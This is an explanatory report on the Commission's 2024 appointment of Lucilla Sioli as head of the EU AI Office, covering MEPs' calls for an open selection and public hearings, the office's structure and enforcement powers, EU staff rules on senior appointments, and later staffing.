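# The appointment of Lucilla Sioli as head of the EU AI Office and the objections of MEPs

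## The AI Office and how its first head was named

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and coordinates EU policy on AI. On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that Lucilla Sioli, one of its directors, would lead the office. Some of the members of the European Parliament (MEPs) who had negotiated those rules had wanted an open selection, an internationally known expert and public hearings, and they worried about the office's staffing and independence. Three of the negotiators, Kim van Sparrentak, Svenja Hahn and Axel Voss, had put a written question to the Commission in April. Outside Parliament, the civil-society group CAIDP Europe welcomed the office's timely creation but regretted the "opacity" around it in its *EU AI Office* (2024).

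### The rules the office enforces

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans some uses, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as education, banking and policing, and leaves most other systems alone or requires only transparency. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

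Article 53 of the act sets basic duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation, including an account of how it trained and tested the model, and give this to the AI Office on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their model poses a systemic risk. To show that they comply, providers may follow a code of practice drafted under the AI Office. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

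Marcelin gives harm to democratic processes or to public and economic security as examples of systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities to pose such a risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against cyberattack, according to the guide to the act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

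National authorities in the 27 member states police AI systems, while the European Commission alone polices general-purpose models. In the recitals, or opening statements, of its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), the Commission explained why it was building up its own office. It said AI was spreading quickly, especially through the most advanced models, and the EU needed expertise at its own level to understand those models and enforce the coming law. The slow start at national level since then lends that reasoning some support. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact, yet Marcelin counted only eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026.

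In November 2025 the Commission proposed that its AI Office take over some supervision from national authorities. The Office would supervise AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The resulting amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026.

Providers of new models have had to meet their duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are testing a model ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and every level of access that the provider's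 own employees have. They may also require the provider to switch off logging of what they do with the model.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office investigates and helps prepare the decision, but the Commission decides. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, lower or raise the fine. The office hopes this process will rarely be needed. Its first tool is what the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues, in which officials press a provider to improve how it handles risk.

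### A directorate inside DG CONNECT

Despite its name, the AI Office is part of the Commission rather than a separate body. The Commission divides its staff into directorates-general, which resemble ministries, and these into directorates and units. Under Article 1 of the January 2024 decision, the office belongs to the administrative structure of DG CONNECT, the directorate-general for digital policy. It works under DG CONNECT's annual management plan and follows the Commission's internal processes. According to a footnote in the decision, it is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules. Unlike an EU agency, it has no legal personality or governing board of its own.

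The AI Act likewise defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the AI Office in the law counts as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". That wording does not remove the Commission's power to choose the office's head.

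In January 2024 the news site Euractiv obtained a draft decision that placed the office within the Commission and gave it a separate budget line. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*, how much autonomy the office would have was still under discussion, and it might have its own political objectives or simply extend the unit already responsible for the AI Act. In the final text, the office's operating money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU fund for digital technology.

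The Commission created the office by restructuring DG CONNECT's Department A, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported the day after the announcement. Sioli was the director of this department, which covered AI and digital industry.

Sioli is an economist with doctorates from the University of Southampton and the Catholic University of Milan, and has worked for the Commission since 1997. These details come from IHI's *Lucilla Sioli*, a biography published by the Innovative Health Initiative, a research partnership on whose governing board she sits. She was a head of unit before becoming a director, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *EU Opens AI Office to Support Implementation of the AI Act* (2024).

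Sioli is now responsible for carrying out the AI Act, for the EU's strategy to increase the use of AI, for research funding in the field, and for innovation in sectors such as healthcare, robotics and manufacturing. Her role is this broad because the 2024 decision made the office responsible both for investigating infringements and for speeding up the "development, roll-out and use of trustworthy AI systems".

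### From January to June 2024

The Commission adopted the decision setting up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, about six weeks after Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on the AI Act. It wanted preparations to start before the law was final, so the decision took effect early, on 21 February. The office's officials were to come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The decision has nine articles, covering matters from international cooperation to financing, but none deals with a head or how to choose one.

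Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In the debate the day before, Brando Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs who had led Parliament's work on the law, said the AI Office would help companies start complying before the rules took effect. Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, quotes him on this but contains nothing about who should run the office.

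Later that month, Kroet reported in *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved* that the Commission had told Euronews it would start selecting a head only once the act had full approval, which it expected in May. Until then, two policy units of DG CONNECT, A1 and A2, would do the office's work "with their current hierarchies". The Commission added that "commission procedures" would apply to management posts, an early sign that it planned no special process for this one. It was already recruiting for policy and technical jobs, with a deadline of 27 March. The names circulating for the top post were Sioli and Dragoș Tudorache, the other co-rapporteur.

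The post was still open on 15 May, when Sioli said at the European Business Summit that an official communication would come "in the next couple of weeks" and that the restructuring needed the approval of the College of Commissioners, the Commission's political leadership. She also said that more than 500 people had applied for the data scientist positions. The next day, Table.Media's *AI Office: Why the unfilled management position is a problem* (2024) reported that Roberto Viola, the director-general of DG CONNECT, would not discuss the selection.

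EU ministers approved the AI Act on 21 May. Two days later, EU officials told Euronews that the head of the AI Office might not be named until after the summer, because the commissioners had yet to approve the new structure (Kroet, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer*). The European elections on 6–9 June could delay the appointment further. According to the same article, the Commission had said earlier that it would look for candidates after the act was published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

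The announcement came on 29 May and surprised the press. Kroet wrote in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* that the Commission had gone ahead despite earlier indications, "including from Sioli herself", that approval would take longer. That is a little unfair to Sioli, whose forecast of a couple of weeks had been right to the day. Unnamed officials had forecast a wait until after the summer.

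If the Commission began looking for a head when ministers approved the act, it had eight days to find one. If it meant to wait until the act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, it made the appointment before then. Either way, there was little time for a competition among outside candidates. The timing fits better with a reorganisation in which the director of the old directorate stayed on as director of the new one.

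The announcement gave Sioli's appointment little prominence. The Commission's press release, reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, refers to the "Head of the AI Office" without naming her. Brandstätter and Hersey (2024), in *EU AI Office unveils broader structure and plans for guidance*, wrote that the Commission had confirmed Sioli as director. The press quotations, collected in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*, were about the institution. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, said that the office's "140 talented women and men" would give the Commission the expertise it needed. Kroet reported that the Commission still had to recruit about 80 of the 140.

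The new structure took effect on 16 June, a week after the elections. Little changed in practice, because existing staff had been doing the office's work for months.

### Five units and two advisers

The office opened with five units. The table lists their tasks, from the Commission's press release, and their heads, from Agence Europe's news brief *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (17 June 2024).

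| Unit | Main tasks | Head in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation and Compliance | Uniform application of the AI Act; investigations and sanctions | Kilian Gross |
| AI Safety | Systemic risks of very capable models; evaluation and testing | Vacant |
| Excellence in AI and Robotics | Research funding; support for European generative AI | Cécile Huet |
| AI for Societal Good | International projects, for example in weather modelling and cancer diagnosis | Martin Bailey |
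| AI Innovation and Policy Coordination | EU AI strategy; investment and take-up of AI; support for testing new systems | Małgorzata Nikowska |

Gross also came from inside the Commission, having been in charge of developing and coordinating AI policy at DG CONNECT. The first two units in the table are mainly responsible for enforcing the AI Act, while the other three mostly fund or promote AI. The Commission has since added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science (European Commission, *European AI Office*).

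The structure also includes two advisers, one for international affairs and a lead scientific adviser, who is meant to ensure "scientific excellence" in the evaluation of models. According to the press release, the office works under the lead scientific adviser's guidance. Stieffatre, in *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*, took that to mean the head herself would work under the adviser's guidance. On that reading, a scientist would steer the technical judgement of an office run by an economist with a long career in the Commission.

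In June 2024 the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the AI Safety unit were both empty, and an internal source told Agence Europe not to expect names before the summer. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety post stayed vacant until December 2025. The Commission had filled every other leading position by the time the office opened, and the two it left empty were those most directly concerned with testing general-purpose models.

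## The MEPs' case for an open selection

Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss (2024), in *Selection procedure for and profile of the director*, asked the Commission how it would choose the head of its AI Office. They submitted the priority question, P-001077/2024, on 11 April, seven weeks before the Commission announced Sioli's appointment. The Commission has a shorter deadline for answering priority questions.

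The three MEPs thought the AI Office needed strong leadership because it would help write the detailed rules that put the AI Act into practice, notably the obligations on general-purpose models with systemic risk. They wanted an international expert with a proven record and a trusted reputation, who understood both the technology and its governance. The director would have to coordinate with academics, civil society and small companies, and stand firm against "unprecedented lobbying efforts". The director also needed to be a capable manager, because the office had to attract and keep very good people.

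They then asked the Commission what procedure it would use to find the candidate with the best credentials, and how it would attract people with international expertise and leadership in AI. They also asked whether the candidates would be available for public hearings before Parliament.

The text does not name Sioli, and the MEPs did not explicitly ask for a competition open to outsiders, but their question about attracting international candidates makes little sense without one. They may well have had Sioli in mind, since the press had linked her to the post in March. *The special April edition*, a client newsletter from the consultancy Publyon, reported the MEPs' question together with a rumour that Sioli would get the job.

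All three had been shadow rapporteurs on the AI Act, meaning that they negotiated the law for political groups that did not hold the rapporteur's post. Hahn and Van Sparrentak worked on the act in the internal market committee, and Voss in the civil liberties committee (Benifei, Artigas and colleagues, 2025, *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*). Van Sparrentak is a Green, Hahn belongs to the liberal Renew group and Voss to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), which is also the political family of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Because Voss's name is on it, the question is hard to dismiss as an attack from the opposition.

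### A tense spring for appointments

The Commission was already defending another appointment. In January 2024 it had chosen Markus Pieper, a German MEP from von der Leyen's own party, as its envoy for small and medium-sized enterprises, a post with a base salary of €17,000 a month. On 29 March a group of MEPs wrote to question the choice. They alleged that Pieper had scored worse than other candidates, who reportedly included a Czech MEP from Renew and a Swedish business lobbyist.

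Four of von der Leyen's commissioners also had doubts. Schickler reported in *Commission vanguard turn on von der Leyen envoy pick* that Josep Borrell, Thierry Breton, Paolo Gentiloni and Nicolas Schmit had written to her on 27 March asking that all the commissioners discuss the allegations. None of the four belonged to the EPP, and Schmit was running against her for the presidency. A Commission spokesperson said the appointment had been "in full compliance" with the procedures. Pieper gave up the post in April before starting work.

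The affair helps explain why MEPs were asking about procedure, but it also weakens the argument that a competition is enough, because Pieper had been through one. The competition did produce scores that his critics could cite when they challenged the result. Outsiders have no such scores to examine if the Commission simply moves a director from an old directorate to its successor.

By May the MEPs' unhappiness about the AI Office had reached the press. Table.Media wrote on 16 May that the selection was not going as parliamentarians would like. Digital Watch's *Leadership vacancy stalls EU AI office development* reported that three MEPs were dissatisfied with the transparency and progress of recruitment and of the search for a head. The office had a small budget, an overworked staff and 64 things to deliver. eco's *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2024), a bulletin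 from a German internet industry association, reported that Euractiv also covered MEPs' calls for more transparency in the week of 20 to 26 May. The three MEPs Digital Watch mentioned, but did not name, may have been the three who signed the April question, but the only evidence for that is the matching number.

Neither of the act's co-rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, signed that question, and there is no known letter or public statement by either of them about Sioli's appointment. One of them may have commented in the Brussels trade press, much of which is open only to subscribers. The demands for an international expert and for public hearings came from Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss.

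### The argument and its weak points

The April question implies an argument with four premises:

1. The AI Office has unusual power over some of the world's largest companies.
2. Its head affects whom it can hire and how well it resists pressure from those companies.
3. An open contest with public hearings tests whether a candidate is fit for such a job.
4. An internal move does not.

The office's power is the easiest of these points to establish, given what the AI Act lets it demand of model providers. The head cannot impose fines alone, because the Commission has the final say, but the office does most of the work of deciding which companies to investigate and how hard to push them before a case reaches the commissioners.

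There is less evidence that the head's reputation affects hiring. The best statement of the idea is about a different post, the office's lead scientific adviser. Petropoulos and Reddel argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office would struggle to recruit scientists without a well-qualified person in that role. They compared the office with the British and American governments' AI safety institutes. Within three months of its founding, the British institute had hired people with a combined 50 years of experience at leading AI companies, and it had the prominent researcher Yoshua Bengio on its advisory board. The American institute had made Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, its head of AI safety.

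These examples show that a government body can recruit well-known specialists quickly, but not that a famous director attracts them. Petropoulos and Reddel themselves mentioned a competing explanation, that a suitable adviser could earn a six- or seven-figure salary at a leading AI company. An office led by a famous scientist would still have to compete with those salaries.

The MEPs' doubts about internal candidates for the adviser's post soon proved justified. That October, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission had first looked for an adviser among officials of the EU institutions, found no one suitable and opened the search to outsiders. This supports the MEPs' view that the most specialised knowledge of AI lay outside the institutions. It tells us less about the directorship, which also requires the ability to run a department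 and steer rules through the Commission.

A public hearing would have shown how a candidate handled hostile questions and put answers about lobbying and independence on the record. It would have shown less about how someone manages a department over several years. An internal candidate such as Sioli has an advantage there, because her superiors have watched her do it. The claim that an internal move involves no test of fitness therefore goes too far, although Parliament and the public cannot see such a test or check its result. The MEPs' case is strongest as an argument about public confidence in the choice, and weaker as an argument that the Commission would choose badly.

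CAIDP Europe also complained about a lack of transparency. It called the new body a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate. It wanted a real consultation on what each unit would do, and to know what part the Commission's justice department, which is responsible for fundamental rights, would play. The group criticised how the Commission had set up the office but did not object to Sioli herself.

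Timing was a practical difficulty for the MEPs. In late April, Parliament held its last full session before the elections, and the new Parliament was not due to form its committees until mid-July. A competition that began once ministers had approved the AI Act could hardly have reached a public hearing before then. Yet the three MEPs in Digital Watch's report were also unhappy with the slow pace. The Commission could have met both complaints by naming an acting head and holding a competition in the autumn, but this was not proposed in the April question.

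### Tudorache as a possible candidate

Since March, press reports had named Tudorache, himself an MEP, as Sioli's rival for the post. Kroet still mentioned him as a possible head in late May. He was not standing for re-election and, according to Digital Watch, had not confirmed what he would do next.

If Tudorache had applied, a hearing would have meant MEPs questioning a colleague who had led their own work on the law. They would not have been neutral, and a rival from the Commission could reasonably have complained. But a public hearing would have let everyone see how they treated him, and it would have subjected a politician moving into a Commission job to the same scrutiny as an official promoted within it.

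Nothing in the record shows that the April question was meant to help him. Hahn belonged to his political group, but Voss and Van Sparrentak did not. The three also asked for a candidate with a deep understanding of AI technology, which is a demanding requirement for a legislator as well as an economist.

On 13 June, two weeks after Sioli's appointment, Table.Media (2024) reported another rumour, citing the news service Contexte, that Tudorache would head the AI Safety unit. He had argued strongly during the negotiations for a European AI agency or office. Publyon (2024) treated the move as settled, listing him as the unit's head and saying he had recently joined the AI Office.

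The post was still empty when the office opened, Agence Europe reported, and the Commission eventually gave it to Lucilla Sioli. It is unclear from the reports whether the Commission ever offered Tudorache the job, whether he wanted it, or why he was not appointed.

### Pressure on the office's later work

After the appointment, MEPs turned to how the office worked, starting with the code of practice for general-purpose models. In early July 2024 seven MEPs wrote to the AI Office about who would help to draft it. An edition of the EU AI Act Newsletter, summarised in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast The EU AI Act Newsletter*, lists them as Benifei, Hahn, Kateřina Konečná, Sergey Lagodinsky, Van Sparrentak, Voss and Kosma Złotowski. Benifei had now joined the three MEPs who wrote the April question, though on a different subject.

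The seven had learned that the Commission meant to begin with the model providers alone. According to ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024), they warned that this "unilateral approach" could weaken the code, because dominant companies might define the practices on their own terms. They asked for a process that included other companies, civil society and academics. The Dutch trade publication Computable described the worry as Big Tech in effect writing its own rules.

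The office did widen the process. Later in July, Publyon relayed a Euractiv report that the office planned to consult civil society on the drafting. When work on the code opened on 30 September, about 1,000 participants attended online, including academics and civil-society groups. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this. Model providers also kept their own separate workshops with the people who chaired the drafting.

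MEPs also wanted a more regular way to question the Commission. In July, Benifei announced plans for a group to monitor how it carried out the act, and by the end of the month Parliament had agreed to create one (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU lawmakers approve working group to monitor AI law's implementation*). Parliament usually has little part in applying a law once it has passed, but it already had similar groups for two other digital laws. According to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, the two committees behind the group were concerned about the transparency of the AI Office's staffing. MEPs could raise that concern in the group, but they had no vote on whom the Commission hired.

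In September Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss raised the subject of appointments again, asking how the Commission was selecting the independent experts who would chair the working groups writing the code. They also asked how the chairs could produce an adequate text in the short time available. In August Voss's head of office, Kai Zenner, had co-written an opinion article on who should lead the drafting. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) argued that the chairs' expertise and vision would be crucial. *EU lawmakers question commission's selection of chairs* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported on 24 September that a change in the Commission's leadership might have disrupted the process.

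The Commission published the names on 30 September, before it had answered the MEPs, according to Euronews (2024). They included Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep learning. He was the sort of internationally known expert the three had wanted to head the office. His selection suggests that the Commission could attract such people for a temporary role, but it did not tell the MEPs how it had chosen him. They kept asking. Parltrack's *Written questions of Svenja Hahn* lists a formal question, dated 5 December, on the appointment of the chairs and vice-chairs.

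In June 2026, Benifei and 40 other MEPs directly asked the Commission to publish the selection procedure for another post and the full assessment of conflicts of interest, as reported in Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). The Commission had appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial group Siemens, to advise it on how to speed up the use of AI in industry. In September the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the appointment. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) welcomed the inquiry on behalf of the campaign group Transparency International EU in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

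Snabe was an outsider with high standing in business, and his critics objected to his ties to industry. In April 2024, the three MEPs had asked for a director who was both internationally known in AI and able to resist lobbying. Many of the people with the strongest reputations in the field have worked for companies the AI Office regulates, so an open search would have had to examine candidates' interests as closely as their expertise.

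## The Commission's case for an internal appointment

There is no known written answer from the Commission to the three MEPs' priority question. The Commission normally has three weeks to answer one, so a reply was due well before it named Sioli. The closest it came to an answer was in March 2024, before the MEPs had asked, when a spokesperson told Kroet that "commission procedures" would apply to management posts. That partly answers the MEPs' question about procedure, but doesn't cover how the Commission would attract international experts or whether candidates would appear before Parliament.

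The case for the appointment therefore has to come mostly from the Commission's staff rules and its 2018 defence of a much more controversial choice.

### How the Commission fills a director's post

A director in the EU civil service holds grade AD 14 or AD 15 and ranks above the heads of unit and below the director-general. Under the Staff Regulations, the law on the employment of EU officials, the Commission can fill such a post through a competition or by moving an official who already has a suitable grade.

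Under Article 4 of those regulations, the Commission must tell its staff about a vacant post once it decides to fill it. The European Ombudsman noted in a 2018 investigation that the Commission's own policy on senior managers requires it to publish such vacancies "as a general rule", because this is the best guarantee of finding the most suitable person. A published vacancy is not always open to outsiders. According to the European Commission (2025), officials of the EU institutions usually fill management posts, and outsiders can apply for some of them "in certain circumstances".

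The General Court's judgment in *James Flett v European Commission* (2025) shows how a competition works in practice. Flett, a Commission lawyer, had applied to be a principal legal adviser, a post at the same grades as a director.

1. The Commission published the vacancy and its criteria on 23 May 2022, and eight people applied.
2. A pre-selection panel asked each of them five questions on 8 September and scored the answers.
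3. On 27 October the Consultative Committee on Appointments, which screens candidates for senior posts, kept the three with the highest scores.
4. The three went on to management tests at an assessment centre and, on 1 December, an interview with the committee.
5. The committee put one candidate forward for an interview with the Commission's president, who delegated it to the head of her private office.
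6. The Commission appointed that candidate on 25 January 2023.

The process took eight months. Flett had the highest score after the first interviews, but the committee decided that he lacked the right mix of skills and experience. He argued that a shortlist of one broke the rules, but the court disagreed.

The College of Commissioners makes the final decision on appointing a senior manager. The commissioner for human resources proposes the appointment after the president has consulted the commissioners responsible for the policy area and agreed to the proposal. The public can read the vacancy notice and learn who got the job, but sees little of what happens in between. Only people with a "need to know" may see candidates' files, according to the Commission's privacy notice for applicants, *Protection of your personal data*. The Commission destroys the files ten years after a selection ends.

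Article 7(1) lets the Commission assign officials, "solely in the interest of the service", to posts that match their grade. When an official's position in the staffing plan moves too, EU case law calls this reassignment with post. The Commission considers that no vacancy arises in such cases, so it need not advertise the post or compare candidates.

That view caused a row in 2018 over Martin Selmayr, who ran the private office of the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker. On 21 February the College appointed Selmayr deputy secretary-general. Minutes later, it made him secretary-general, the Commission's most senior civil servant. The Ombudsman found maladministration. She accepted that the Commission could reassign officials when it reorganised a department, but said the EU courts had limited this power. Under their rulings, the institution should have a procedure for finding the most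 competent person if the new job is important, needs specific skills, differs from the official's old one and has wide effects.

The European Commission rejected her reading in a formal reply. It said that reassignment needed no exceptional circumstances and that the rules did not make competition the norm. It had reassigned officials to posts at director-general level or equivalent 49 times under Juncker and 59 times under the previous Commission. It also said that the court ruling on which the Ombudsman based her limit concerned "a very specific situation".

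### Which route Sioli took

The public record does not show how the Commission appointed Sioli, but several things suggest it did not hold a competition. The Commission's list of past vacancies gives each senior post a reference number. The list includes every number from 10443 to 10462, all from 2024, and none of these 20 posts is head of the AI Office. They include the heads of the Commission's home affairs department and its anti-fraud office, and the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. In 2023 the Commission also advertised for the director of another DG CONNECT directorate, for digital excellence and science infrastructure.

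The list may leave out notices that went only to staff, so it is not conclusive. But if the Commission waited for ministers to approve the AI Act before it started looking, as it had said it would, it had no time for a competition like Flett's. Most likely the Commission either reassigned Sioli or left her in her post while her directorate's name and tasks changed. If it did hold a selection, the file should exist until 2034.

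Reassigning Sioli would have been easier to defend legally than Selmayr's reassignment. His permanent rank was equivalent to a director's, and the Ombudsman objected to his reaching the top post without a genuine contest. Sioli was already a director and remained one.

It is harder to say whether her job stayed the same. CAIDP Europe had complained that the office was only a "slight adaptation" of the old directorate. If that is true, it helps the Commission, because a director whose job has barely changed needs no new selection. But the office also gained the task of investigating and testing the world's most capable AI models, and the Commission was keen to present it as something new. Commissioner Thierry Breton, quoted by Eunews (2024), said it would strengthen Europe's role as "the global standard-setting body in the field". If the office is as new as the Commission suggested, the argument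 for a proper search under the Ombudsman's test is stronger.

No court has ruled on the point. An official who wanted the job could have complained and then sued, as Flett did, but none is known to have done so.

### Reasons for choosing an insider

The Commission has given no known public explanation for choosing Sioli. When it set up the office, it stressed urgency and drew on DG CONNECT's staff. In June 2024 the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported on a Commission official's talk at one of its conferences. The official described the AI Act as part of a strategy dating back to 2018 and said the office would continue some of the work already under way.

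That reasoning extends easily to keeping the director, though the Commission is not known to have made this argument publicly. The directorate already had a head who knew the law and the staff. Appointing an outsider would have meant finding Sioli another post and giving the newcomer time to learn how the Commission works. In the Selmayr dispute, the Commission said that a secretary-general needed "extensive experience" of its working methods and decision-making. The head of the AI Office needs some of the same knowledge, because the office's proposals for fines or new rules have to get through the rest of the Commission.

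The Commission probably also chose an internal candidate to save time. In May 2024, Kroet expected the act's first bans to apply in November and the rules for general-purpose models the following May. Both took effect about three months later than that. Even so, an eight-month competition that began when ministers approved the act would have ended in late January 2025, just before the bans took effect on 2 February. A successful outsider might then have had to serve a notice period.

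However, the Commission had created much of this time pressure itself. It set up the office in January 2024 and could have advertised the top job then. On Flett's timetable, the office would have had a head by late September. Existing units were already doing the work, so waiting would not have stopped it. Urgency was a better reason to name an acting head than to make a permanent appointment without a competition.

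The Commission may also have wanted to avoid a repeat of 2023, when it chose the American economist Fiona Scott Morton as its chief competition economist. She would have had a say in fines on large American technology companies, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Euronews recalled the affair in 2025, when it reported that the Commission would prefer a European as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. An internationally known AI expert could easily have provoked a similar backlash, particularly one from an American company or university. Any Commission official considering an international search in 2024 would have remembered the affair, but no evidence shows that it influenced the choice of Sioli.

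### Why Parliament had no hearing

The MEPs' request for public hearings had a precedent in the selection of the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. The Commission was taking applications for that job in June 2024, as the AI Office's new structure took effect. The IAPP reported that the Commission expected up to 50 applications. The Commission would shortlist at least three people, who would face a public hearing in Parliament and a closed meeting with the member states.

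The EU's data protection regulation requires a public call for candidates for European Data Protection Supervisor and a shortlist of at least three, but it lets Parliament's committee decide whether to hold a hearing. Parliament and the member states appoint the supervisor together. There is good reason to involve Parliament, since the supervisor polices the Commission, which should not be able to pick its own watchdog.

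The directors of EU agencies usually appear before Parliament as well. At the European Food Safety Authority, for example, the Commission proposes a list of candidates after an open competition, and the agency's management board nominates one of them. The authority's founding law then requires the nominee to make a statement to Parliament and answer MEPs' questions before taking up the post. Each agency's founding law sets its own rules.

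The AI Office has no founding law of that kind. The AI Act treats it as part of the Commission and gives its head no separate status, term of office or powers. Sioli is one of many directors in the Commission, and even the directors-general above her take up their posts without a hearing. Parliament instead questions the commissioners, who are politically responsible for their departments, before it votes on the Commission as a whole.

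MEPs could have sought a different arrangement while negotiating the act. Tudorache had pushed for an AI agency or office at European level, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). A separate agency would have needed rules for appointing its director, which could have included a hearing. Parliament then approved, by a large majority, a law that left the office inside the Commission. It is difficult to fault the Commission for not applying a procedure that Parliament had left out of the law.

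The Commission could still have offered a hearing voluntarily. Its best reason not to is in its 2018 reply to the Ombudsman, where it warned against letting senior appointments become "the object of negotiations between Member States and/or political parties". Officials are supposed to serve whichever commissioners are in office, and that gets harder if they owe their jobs to a deal between political groups. The risk was real in 2024, with a sitting MEP among the rumoured candidates. But Van Sparrentak and colleagues had asked whether candidates would be available for hearings, and had not asked for a vote or a veto. MEPs could have questioned the candidates in public and left the decision to the College, which would have limited the room for bargaining.

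### Lawful but closed

The appointment was probably lawful, but that does little to answer the three MEPs, who had not accused the Commission of breaking any rules. A lawful procedure can still leave outsiders unable to apply or to judge the result. Parliament made much the same point about Selmayr in April 2018, when it declared that the Commission's "tradition of non-publication" had reached its limits and fell short of modern standards of transparency. The Ombudsman agreed. The European Parliament's *Appointment procedures in the EU institutions* (2019), a study for its budgetary control committee, recommended rewriting Articles 7 and 29 of the Staff Regulations to make them clearer and harder to misapply.

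Sioli's appointment is only partly comparable to Selmayr's. The Ombudsman found that the Commission had run a selection for deputy secretary-general just to make him eligible for the higher post, and the College's agenda did not mention his second promotion. Nothing similar is known about Sioli's appointment, and her name had been in the press for two months. The Ombudsman also proposed a published vacancy notice and outside members on the appointments committee only for the selection of a secretary-general.

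An ordinary competition would not have satisfied the MEPs either. When the Commission chooses a deputy director-general, the appointments committee consists entirely of the Commission's own senior officials and commissioners' aides. In Flett's case, such a committee put forward only one name. The MEPs' underlying objection was to how the Commission appoints all its directors, and the AI Office was an unusually important example.

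The MEPs have a stronger case when they object to the Commission's silence. The Commission could have told them in April that it planned to keep the existing director, and why, without changing the procedure or giving Parliament any say in the outcome. In 2018 the Ombudsman had warned that the Commission's "evasive, defensive and legalistic" replies about Selmayr had made people more suspicious.

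Her successor's inquiry into the Commission's envoy for industrial AI is unlikely to settle how open the appointment of a director should be, because the envoy is a special adviser and the Commission has separate rules for special advisers. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) describes the case, which began with a complaint from four civil-society organisations about an alleged conflict of interest.

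## Staffing, expertise and independence since the appointment

### From a plan for 100 to a staff of 140

The Commission first planned an AI Office of about 100 people, 80 from outside the Commission and 20 from within it. Member states, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked at a meeting around the start of February 2024 how the Commission would pay for the office and whether it would have enough staff, according to Kroet in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money from the EU's long-term budget, which runs until 2027.

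In May the Commission raised the figure to 140 staff, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit. The number of new recruits had hardly changed, so most of the increase seems to have come from counting more of the directorate's existing staff.

Axel Voss, one of the three MEPs who had signed the April question, complained about this kind of counting in December. He wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) that the office had about 85 staff but only about 30 worked on the AI Act. The Commission had promised 80 extra people for the act a year earlier, and it now seemed to be spreading them across everything the office did. Voss wanted more than 200 people by the end of 2025 in the two units that enforce the act, Regulation and Compliance (A2) and AI Safety (A3). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, had already promised 200 for the team that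 enforces the EU's law on online platforms.

The office grew in 2025, but apparently more slowly than it had hoped. In May the Commission was aiming for 140 full-time posts by the end of the year, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. By about September it planned to recruit another 35 people by December, which would have brought the total to roughly 160, as reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. But in June 2026 Virkkunen told a Polish MEP, Piotr Müller, only that the office had "more than 140 staff members", according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

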